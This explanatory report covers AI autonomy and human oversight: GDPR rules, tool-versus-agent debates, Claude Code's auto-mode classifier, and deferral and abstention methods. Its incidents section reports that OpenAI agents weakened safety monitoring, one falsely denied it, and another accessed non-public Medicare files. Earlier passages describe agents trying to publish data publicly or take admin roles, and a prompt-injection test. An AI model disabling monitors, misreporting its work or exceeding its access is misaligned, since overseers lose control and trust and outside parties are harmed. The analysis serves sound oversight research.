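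The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases where automated decisions are allowed, and clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would settle an old dispute in lenders' favour, since a human clerk can always assess a loan. A year later, the Datenschutzkonferenz was still treating Article 22 as a ban.

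### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws like these wrongly assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that the evidence suggests they can't do so effectively. Green says in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) that reviewers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule.

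If the reviewers can't catch the errors, the oversight rule may do harm. An agency can adopt a flawed system and answer critics by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame, while the officials who bought the system and the company that sold it avoid it. Without the rule, the agency might have had to defend the system on its merits.

Green proposes shifting the main check from individual cases to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then be able to review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

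One reply is that a human reviewer can do more than catch the software's errors. A refused applicant may want to tell someone about the six months without pay, and a reviewer with real authority can make an exception that the rules don't provide for. The rights to respond and to contest a decision serve this purpose. They can work even if reviewers are poor at spotting mistakes on their own, because the applicant can point them out.

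Another reply is that institutions fail too. Robodebt ran for more than four years even though Australia had a cabinet, a parliament and an ombudsman. Green can answer that none of them required evidence about averaging before the first debt notice went out. A trial comparing averaged income with real payslips for a few hundred people would have exposed the problem in weeks.

Supporters of the AI Act can add that Article 14 requires more than having a person present. Overseers must have the means to understand and stop the system, and their employers must train them and give them authority. This answers part of Green's objection, but an organisation can do all of this without measuring how many of the system's mistakes its overseers catch.

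Green's argument is strongest when the rule itself is wrong, as with averaging, because a reviewer who applies the same rule will repeat the error. It is weaker for isolated mistakes, such as a debt recorded against the wrong person. A review before launch would probably miss such a mistake, but the person refused a loan because of it can often spot it quickly if the lender has told them what the decision was based on.

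## Software agents that act with fewer approvals

A coding agent is a general-purpose model that works on a computer and can do far more than write software. In August 2026, the maker of one widely used agent stopped asking most of its individual users to approve each action. People were arguing about whether AI could remain limited to giving advice well before such agents existed.

### Would advisory AI stay advisory?

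In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell considered whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. The institute assumed that such an AI would be an agent pursuing a goal, so its designers would have to get the goal exactly right. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had neglected a safer design, "tool" AI.

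Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver to take it or ask for another. A tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. The tool then displays that action and its likely effects, while the agent carries it out. In most software, calculating an action and carrying it out are separate steps, so programmers can leave out the second. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a program that only displays its calculations to deceive anyone, and he thought people should by default picture even a very general AI as working this way.

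The two steps have turned out to be separable, but this also makes it easy to add the second one later, as Google did with its cooling software. The default picture has been a poor forecast, since the leading AI companies now sell agents. Karnofsky also suggested that people could drop particular steps of human review, one field at a time, once it was clear that the process worked. That suggestion has held up better, and Utah's prescription pilots are built on much the same idea.

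The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will keep turning tools into agents, partly because human approval is slow. If a model takes 10 seconds to work out each command and a person takes 10 seconds to approve it, they complete 180 commands an hour, and removing the person would double that. If a better model needs only one second and the person still takes 10, they complete about 327 commands an hour, while the model alone would complete 3,600. Approval therefore reduces output by half with the slower model and by about nine-tenths with the faster one.

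People can also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where players may consult a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, Gwern writes, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn, because an agent can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. This might have helped DeepMind's cooling networks, which had learned mostly from one controller's habits. Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool. But that argument is about performance, and an agent's ability to act also gives it more ways to cause harm than a tool has.

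The commercial argument has held up well in software development. Feng and colleagues suggest that the usual benchmarks also encourage autonomy, because they measure how accurately agents complete tasks on their own. Other fields have changed more slowly. Gwern expected regulation and the fear of rare disasters to cause delays, and British radiologists still have to sign off every X-ray report. The argument about learning has a more mixed record. Language models acquire much of their knowledge by predicting text that people have already written, which requires no action, but developers then train them further to act.

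In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether very capable AI had to be a single agent. He pictured a large collection of AI services, such as document translation, each of which delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time, as LessWrong defines it. If some services could develop new ones, the collection could eventually perform any task, and agents would be one kind of product among many. Drexler also argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. Gwern's arithmetic supports this, since someone who sets a goal once a day hardly slows the work down.

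This describes fairly well how people use coding agents. They usually choose the task themselves, and it has an end. But companies now build many of these services on the same few general-purpose models. Drexler did anticipate that a service with a narrow task could have broad knowledge of the world, which helps with translation, for instance. In that case, the task is narrow only because of how people set up the system.

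The most cautious proposal is to build a very capable AI that has no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it "Scientist AI". They worry that people can't specify a goal completely, just as legislators can't write a law without loopholes, and that a capable agent will find the gaps. One part of their system would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system would help human scientists and support research on building smarter AI safely.

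Scientist AI could also check what agents propose to do. If an agent wanted to delete a database, it might put the probability of serious harm at 2 per cent, and software would block the deletion if people had set the limit at 0.1 per cent. This largely avoids Gwern's objection about speed, because no person has to review the action. But blocking an action without asking anyone is itself an autonomous decision, so people would be relying on those probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect the probabilities to become more accurate with more computing power, but the proposal is a research plan, so there are no results from actual use to test that against.

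### How a coding agent works

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code combines a model with an ordinary program that can run commands on a computer. They work in a loop:

1. The user sets a task, such as fixing a wrong discount on a shop's checkout page.
2. The model proposes a command, perhaps to search the shop's code for the word "discount".
3. The program compares the command with its permission rules and then runs it, blocks it or asks the user.
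4. The result goes back to the model. It may be a list of files, an error message or a refusal.
5. The model proposes another command, and the loop continues until the task is finished, the model has a question or the user interrupts.

Karnofsky's two steps are still separate here, because the model only produces text and the program runs the commands. The same model is giving advice if the user must approve every command, and is an unsupervised agent if a rule allows all of them.

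Permission rules are easy to make too broad. A rule that lets the agent run any program in Python, a common programming language, also lets it delete files or send them to a stranger, though the rule may look like permission to use one tool. According to Anthropic, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some kind of command in advance by June 2026. Many of these rules allowed almost anything in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

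### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic measured how users' supervision of Claude Code changes with experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

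Anthropic says experienced users interrupt agents more often because they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, whereas beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of careful oversight. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32 per cent), or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the main reasons. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* argues from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners. Experienced users still leave about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

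The trend has other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some beginners may not have found the setting that changes this. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This is a form of escalation, but it depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty. Most of the common reasons for stopping were practical. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, and to get approval for an action in only 11 per cent.

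Anthropic also looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard and that 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the 80 per cent figure is probably too high.

Use has since become heavier. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 and found an average of 20 hours of use per user per week. Approving commands one at a time for that long means reading a great many of them, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stop paying attention to what they approve.

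### Replacing the user's approval with a second AI

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Another AI system, a classifier, now checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier is meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

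Anthropic justified the change partly by how users had handled approvals. Users accepted 97 per cent of requests to run a command, though they rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. To show that, Anthropic needed to know what users do when a command is dangerous.

It hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. They then gave the same commands to the classifier. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

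| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Requiring both to approve would have caught only six more than the classifier alone. The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

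The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and real users may do better than 13.6 per cent. The gap is so large that the classifier would probably still outperform them on commands like these. It might do worse where the danger depends on something only the user knows, for instance that an old-looking folder holds the only copy of a client's data. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping.

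Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the three newest Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attempts are treated as independent, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.4 per cent. But ten runs of one scenario are hardly independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios gives a limit of about 4 per cent.

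In auto mode, the agent makes most decisions on its own, although they are checked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Limits that depend on permissions

Unlike the eye-screening software, which can't send an email however badly someone configures it, a coding agent can send one if its permissions allow it, and may do so as a step towards its task. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website. In another, the agent tried to shut down about two thousand running processes and delete computing jobs. In the third, an employee had asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control.

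None of these actions required a new ability. The agent could already publish files and assign roles, which are normal parts of software work. Only the circumstances made the actions wrong. Engineers can't remove such abilities without making the agent much less useful.

The abilities are also growing quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures them by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need, and the model may take much less. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic cited in February 2026, was nearly five hours. On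 METR's largely software tasks, the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year if it continued:

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10.

The models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. But Anthropic points out that time horizons are measured in an idealised setting, with no human interaction and no real-world consequences.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on jobs of that length, so the horizon doesn't mean it can safely do them alone, and someone has to check each result. With software, checking can be as simple as running a set of tests, which is one reason agents spread there first. But if checking takes an expert most of a day, the user is likely to accept the result after a quick look. Approving each command along the way would take even longer than the full check.

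### The incidents of 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during two coding tasks. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do so, and one then falsely denied having weakened the monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent continues its task past the point where it should stop, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The company was assessing the wider risks and planned stricter safety requirements, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts*. OpenAI didn't count the cases among its most severe, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports.

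Over-persistence could explain the weakened monitoring, because an alert may be one more obstacle to finishing the job, but it explains the denial less well. Language models sometimes give false accounts of their work by mistake, so the denial could have been a mistake or a deliberate deception. Two cases are too few to show how common the behaviour is. Whatever the cause, a reviewer who relies on an agent's account of its work may approve something that didn't happen as described, so retrospective review needs a record that the agent can't alter.

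The other incident affected people who had no part in the agent's work. In June an OpenAI agent doing a health research task got into an Australian government website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files on the site, which publishes statistics. The public learned of this only in September. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and criticised OpenAI's response. Government emails and texts also showed delays in Canberra, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

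Asking the user for approval would have been the wrong kind of check here, because a user can let an agent change the user's own files but can't give it permission to enter somebody else's computer. Like the loan applicant in the first example, the Australian government was affected by a system it had no control over.

### Bounded authority

If an agent has to interpret its instructions to know its limits, a misreading removes those limits. Proposals for *bounded authority* instead put the limits in software outside the model. If the agents in OpenAI's coding tasks had had no access to the monitoring settings, it wouldn't have mattered how they read their instructions.

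Such limits need careful design, even when they only cover spending. Suppose a firm lets an agent buy office supplies and caps each order at 100 euros. The agent could still place fifty orders of 99 euros and spend 4,950. The firm adds a total cap of 500 euros and makes the right to buy expire on Friday. But if the agent can start five helper agents and each inherits its own 500-euro cap, the helpers can spend 2,500 euros between them. To prevent this, the firm has to make them share one budget or forbid the agent to delegate purchases.

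*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a general scheme in which an agent's permissions also shrink when the evidence for them lapses. The person or organisation in charge sets a limit on what the agent may ever do. Within that limit, the agent's current permissions depend on evidence that is valid and applies to present conditions. Good results can restore or widen these permissions, but only up to the limit.

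For example, a firm might test a trading agent in calm markets and then let it trade alone. If prices become volatile, the tests no longer apply because they are valid only for calm markets, even though nobody has changed the agent. The scheme could then lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or let it only make recommendations. A model update can also make earlier tests inapplicable, so the scheme could respond in the same way. This would address a weakness in Utah's pilot, where Doctronic can keep changing its system without restarting the count of successful cases.

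Approvals can also go out of date while an action is waiting. In Shajari's example, the system authorises an order under version 41 of the agent's authority and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit, set out in version 42. A gateway in front of the broker rejects the old order, which then needs a new authorisation. Without this check, the agent could use the old authorisation to exceed its new limit.

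The amount of evidence an agent needs should depend on whether people can undo its actions. Zheng and colleagues consider a code change reversible if a version-control system keeps the earlier copy, but they consider a command to an industrial chemical process irreversible. They expect most business agents to work at or below the third level of their scheme, where people approve actions or can reverse or mitigate them. The scheme also lets a company lower an agent's permission without reassessing its capabilities.

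Shajari tested the scheme only in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker, so it hasn't been tried with real money or against an agent that finds a route around the gateway. Some limits are also much harder to enforce than a spending cap or an order's expiry date. For example, a gateway can't reliably detect whether an email to a customer is misleading, and Shajari accepts that writing such a requirement into the rules doesn't guarantee any protection. Human employees with broad access often hold back because of professional duty or concern for their careers, but Shajari points out that agents don't inherently have either.

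## Abilities a system needs before it can decide alone

A system can calculate correctly and still do the wrong thing. Robodebt's arithmetic was right, but it used annual figures, which couldn't show what anyone had earned in a given fortnight. Besides giving accurate answers, a system that decides alone has to gather the facts, recognise cases it shouldn't decide, carry out the action correctly and detect when conditions have changed. A system that only advises can leave most of this to the person using it, such as a bank clerk who can ring the applicant if a loan application looks odd.

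The systems described so far differ widely in these abilities.

| System | Source of its facts | When it hands over | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling | Thousands of sensors | The AI breaks a constraint, or an operator steps in | Sensor readings, within minutes |
| IDx-DR | Four photographs | The photographs are unusable even after eye drops | A later eye exam, perhaps after a year |
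| Doctronic | The patient's answers and pharmacy records | An answer or a record raises a concern | Someone connects the harm to the renewal |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Files and the results of commands | The classifier blocks several actions | A test fails or the user notices |
| Robodebt | Annual tax figures | Rarely | The recipient finds old payslips |

A system that acts has to meet a stricter standard of accuracy than one that only advises. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test of how often AI models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4 per cent. Someone who gets a strange answer to an easy question can ask again, but a system that acts alone may already have sent a payment based on that answer.

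### Getting the facts from people

A system that interviews people depends on what they tell it, and they may not know which facts are relevant. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by an Oxford-led team (Bean, Payne and colleagues), reports a test of how much this matters with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers asked participants to play the patient and randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

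Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, and people without them did better. The models alone chose the right response in 56.3 per cent of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent, no better than the comparison group.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations. In the rest, they often hadn't received the necessary facts. Even when the models made the correct suggestion, many users left it out of their final answer. A system that acts on its own conclusion doesn't need a user to pick out the right suggestion. But only 34 per cent of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, so the system would have to choose among them much better than the users did.

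The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

These were models from 2024, the participants weren't ill, and nobody had set the models up to conduct an interview. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) found that a better design helps. In this Google study, 13,917 people described their real symptoms to one of five versions of an AI agent. One let the user lead the conversation, while the other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. These four were on average about 28 per cent more accurate, in that their top five diagnoses more often included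 the one a clinician had given. Versions that used standard medical questions did about as well as versions that chose their own. The researchers could check accuracy only for participants who reported a diagnosis, and listing five possible diagnoses falls well short of making a decision.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE system interviewed 100 patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. Before giving its assessment, AMIE summarised what it had understood and invited the patient to correct it. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 per cent of cases. A doctor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. By the rule of three, no stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent. Clinic staff had also excluded emergencies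 beforehand.

Recognising emergencies may be the hardest of these abilities. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health rated 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were. The model could not ask clarifying questions in the test, so it may do better in ordinary use. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that, in the same evaluation, advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or family played down the symptoms.

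Telling a model to ask questions isn't a reliable remedy. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) cites earlier work in which this made diagnoses worse, and evidence that a model can reason well but collect information poorly. A company therefore has to test how the system questions people as well as what it concludes, preferably with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with AI models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real ones. They also struggled to identify the condition in different scenarios from the ones real people found hard.

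### Chow's rule

Even with all the available facts, some cases are too uncertain for a system to decide. *Chow's rule*, which dates from 1970, says when it should hand them over. Let p be the chance that the system's best action is wrong, W the cost of a wrong action and E the cost of escalation. If the system acts, the expected cost is p × W. If it escalates, the cost is E, assuming for now that the person always gets it right. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × W < E, or

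p < E/W.

Suppose it costs the bank 5 euros to have a clerk examine a small loan application, and a wrong decision costs 100 euros on average. The limit on the software's chance of error is then 5/100, or 5 per cent. An application with a 3 per cent chance of error has an expected cost of 3 euros, so the software should decide it. At 8 per cent, the expected cost is 8 euros, so the clerk should decide it.

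*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need to know the exact chance of error, only which side of the limit a case falls on. That becomes difficult when mistakes are expensive. If a wrong decision costs 10,000 euros, the limit falls to 0.05 per cent. By the rule of three, the bank would need about 6,000 cases without a mistake to show that the software meets it.

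The penalty for escalating can also vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) includes this in its rule. When the penalty grows, as it did for Waymo during San Francisco's power cut, the limit rises and the system should decide more of the doubtful cases itself. Waymo's later update to reduce its cars' requests for help follows the same logic.

### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

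Under *selective prediction*, a system decides only the cases it is confident about. Its *coverage* is the share of cases it decides, and its *selective risk* is the share of those decisions that are wrong.

Suppose the bank's software assesses ten applications, with confidence levels of 99, 98, 97, 96, 94, 90, 85, 80, 70 and 60 per cent. It is wrong about those at 90, 70 and 60 per cent. The table uses the same costs of 5 and 100 euros.

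| Confidence needed to act | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% | €300 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | €110 |
| 95% | 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% | €30 |

Raising the threshold to 95 per cent removes all three mistakes, but the clerk has to read six applications instead of none. ChestLink's makers accept low coverage to keep risk low, while Doctronic's caution leads to unnecessary escalations.

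The threshold works only if the model has good *calibration*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right in about 90 per cent of the cases to which it gives 90 per cent confidence. In the example, the software's average confidence is 87 per cent but it is right only 70 per cent of the time, which suggests overconfidence, though ten cases are too few to be sure. If it is right in only 90 per cent of the cases to which it gives 97 per cent confidence, each of those cases has an expected cost of 10 euros and should have gone to the clerk. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites findings that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimated probabilities are far off.

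Good calibration isn't enough for a system to decide alone, because the system must also separate easy cases from hard ones. A model that has 70 per cent confidence in its decision on every application, and is right 70 per cent of the time, is perfectly calibrated. But if it needed 95 per cent confidence to decide alone, it would send every application to a clerk.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Instead of one answer, the system produces a set of answers that should usually include the right one. Suppose software estimates the probability that an eye is diseased or healthy, and its makers want the set to include the truth at least 95 per cent of the time:

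1. They take 99 past patients whose true condition they know and whose photographs they didn't use in training.
2. They give each patient a *calibration score*, which is 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the truth. If the software gave "diseased" 70 per cent and the eye was diseased, the score is 0.3.
3. They sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.8.
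4. For a new patient, the software keeps every answer that would score 0.8 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 20 per cent.

If the software gives a new patient a 90 per cent chance of disease, only "diseased" stays in the set of possible answers, and the software can report it. If the chances are 60 to 40, both answers stay in the set and a doctor has to decide.

The cutoff in step 3 is a *quantile* of the scores. With n past patients and an allowed error rate of α, it is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no higher than the cutoff, in which case the set includes the correct answer. A poor model still meets this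 guarantee, but it keeps both answers in the set more often.

The 95 per cent guarantee covers all patients, including those whose sets contain both answers and so can't be wrong. The error rate among the cases the software decides alone can therefore be higher than 5 per cent. If 600 of 1,000 patients get both answers, all 50 permitted misses could fall among the other 400, an error rate of 12.5 per cent. The guarantee can also hold overall while one group fares much worse. If the sets include the truth for 97 per cent of 900 patients but only 77 per cent of the remaining 100, the overall figure is still 95 per cent.

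### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assumed that the clerk is always right. If the clerk is wrong with probability h, escalating costs E + h × W, and the system should act when

p < E/W + h.

Suppose that referring a case to a clerk costs 5 euros and a wrong decision costs 100 euros. If the clerk is never wrong, letting the system decide alone costs less on average when its chance of error is below 5 per cent. That limit rises to 15 per cent if the clerk is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and to 35 per cent for a trainee who is wrong 30 per cent of the time.

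*Learning to defer* trains a system to recognize which cases people handle better, using past cases that record both the right answer and what people decided. The software can be equally uncertain about two applications but pass only one to the clerk. It passes on the one with a letter about six months without pay and keeps the one that depends on a faint pattern in hundreds of payments. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the classifier caught far more than the testers did, so a system trained on those results would rarely defer to the testers.

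The method fails if the people in the records differ from the people who receive the cases, so a new team would need new records. Using the method can also make the old records unreliable, because a clerk left with only the hard applications, like the radiologists left with only difficult X-rays, may make more mistakes than those records predict.

### When new cases differ from old ones

All these methods use past cases to judge new ones. If the new cases are different, the probabilities in Chow's rule may be wrong. A conformal cutoff no longer gives 95 per cent, because the new patient's score isn't equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. A system that has learned to defer may wrongly estimate both its own accuracy and the clerk's.

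The system may not warn of this, since a model can be very confident about a kind of case it has never encountered. For example, a conformal cutoff calculated from adults' data would not have protected the young people in Baltimore from IDx-DR's false alarms.

Written operating limits help here because they don't depend on the model's confidence. A minimum age of 22 keeps a teenager's photographs out of the software, even if its confidence would have been high. But these limits cover only the differences people anticipated.

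### Do language models know when to abstain?

A general-purpose model can receive almost any question, so it often has to recognise for itself that it can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. One example gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but leaves out the dog's weight. A good response would ask for the weight or say that the answer depends on it.

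Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at abstaining when they should. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which improves results in mathematics and science, reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. On one set of medical questions with missing information, the models almost never abstained. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem.

Sometimes a model detects that a question lacks necessary information and answers anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of such questions. After training on questions of this kind, one model detected the problem in 77.8 per cent of cases but abstained in only 63.6 per cent. The researchers then trained models to state first whether a question was answerable,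 and to stop if it wasn't. These models abstained almost every time they detected missing information. In a system that acts, ordinary software could read that first verdict and block the action if information is missing, but this wouldn't help when the model fails to detect the problem.

One likely reason for the guessing is how developers score models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper written mostly at OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same of four other well-known tests and adds that developers also use one of them for training.

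Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule as an exam. In the bank's example the target is 95 per cent, so a mistake should cost 0.95/0.05 = 19 points. The bank's costs give the same ratio. Compared with asking the clerk, a correct automatic decision saves 5 euros and a wrong one loses 95.

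Newer models do better on at least one test that penalises mistakes. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 difficult factual questions, without letting them search, and told them to answer only if confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025 only three models scored above zero. By December 2026 the leader on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses harder questions, scored 67. The results below are calculated from the published figures and rounded to whole numbers.

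| | GPT-5 (2025) | Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 39% | 36% | 79% |
| Wrong | 49% | 31% | 12% |
| Partly right or no answer | 12% | 33% | 9% |
| Net score | −10 | 5 | 67 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly | 81% | 49% | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 makes far fewer mistakes than Claude 4.1 Opus did a year earlier, mainly because it knows more. When it doesn't get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining to answer, about as often as the older model. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have reduced that rate to 4 per cent, so it is possible to build a system that rarely guesses.

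A system can also achieve a low rate of wrong answers by refusing too much. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models described the same share of subjects correctly, but the one that abstained more gave wrong answers 30 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the other. Several other models declined about half of all questions, which would make them very cautious if they had to decide alone. For this reason, *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls for reporting risk alongside coverage.

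For a system like Doctronic's, noticing that a patient hasn't said whether they have a kidney problem matters more than knowing obscure facts. Most of the evidence on how well models notice missing information comes from older ones, so it is less clear how much the newest have improved at this.

### Carrying out the decision

A system can make a correct decision and still carry it out wrongly. Suppose the bank's software approves a loan of 8,000 euros and sends the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the software tries again, the applicant gets 16,000. The bank can prevent this by giving each loan a unique number and having the payment system reject a second payment with the same number.

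Such failures are more likely in long tasks. If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of completing each of 20 steps, and can't repair its mistakes, it completes the whole task about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰).

Artificial Analysis runs a test based on office work that grades an agent by the final state of the company's databases. This is a better check than asking the agent whether it succeeded, since one of OpenAI's agents falsely denied weakening its monitoring. But an agent can break a rule on the way to a correct end state, so another test counts only the objectives that an agent completes without breaking any rules.

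The situation can also change between the decision and the action, so some systems, such as Google's local cooling controllers, check again just before acting.

### Drift and model updates

*Drift* is a change in the cases a system receives or in how their features relate to outcomes. If more self-employed people start applying to the bank, the applications look different, and software can detect this within days. If interest rates rise, the same applicants may become more likely to default, but their applications would not show it.

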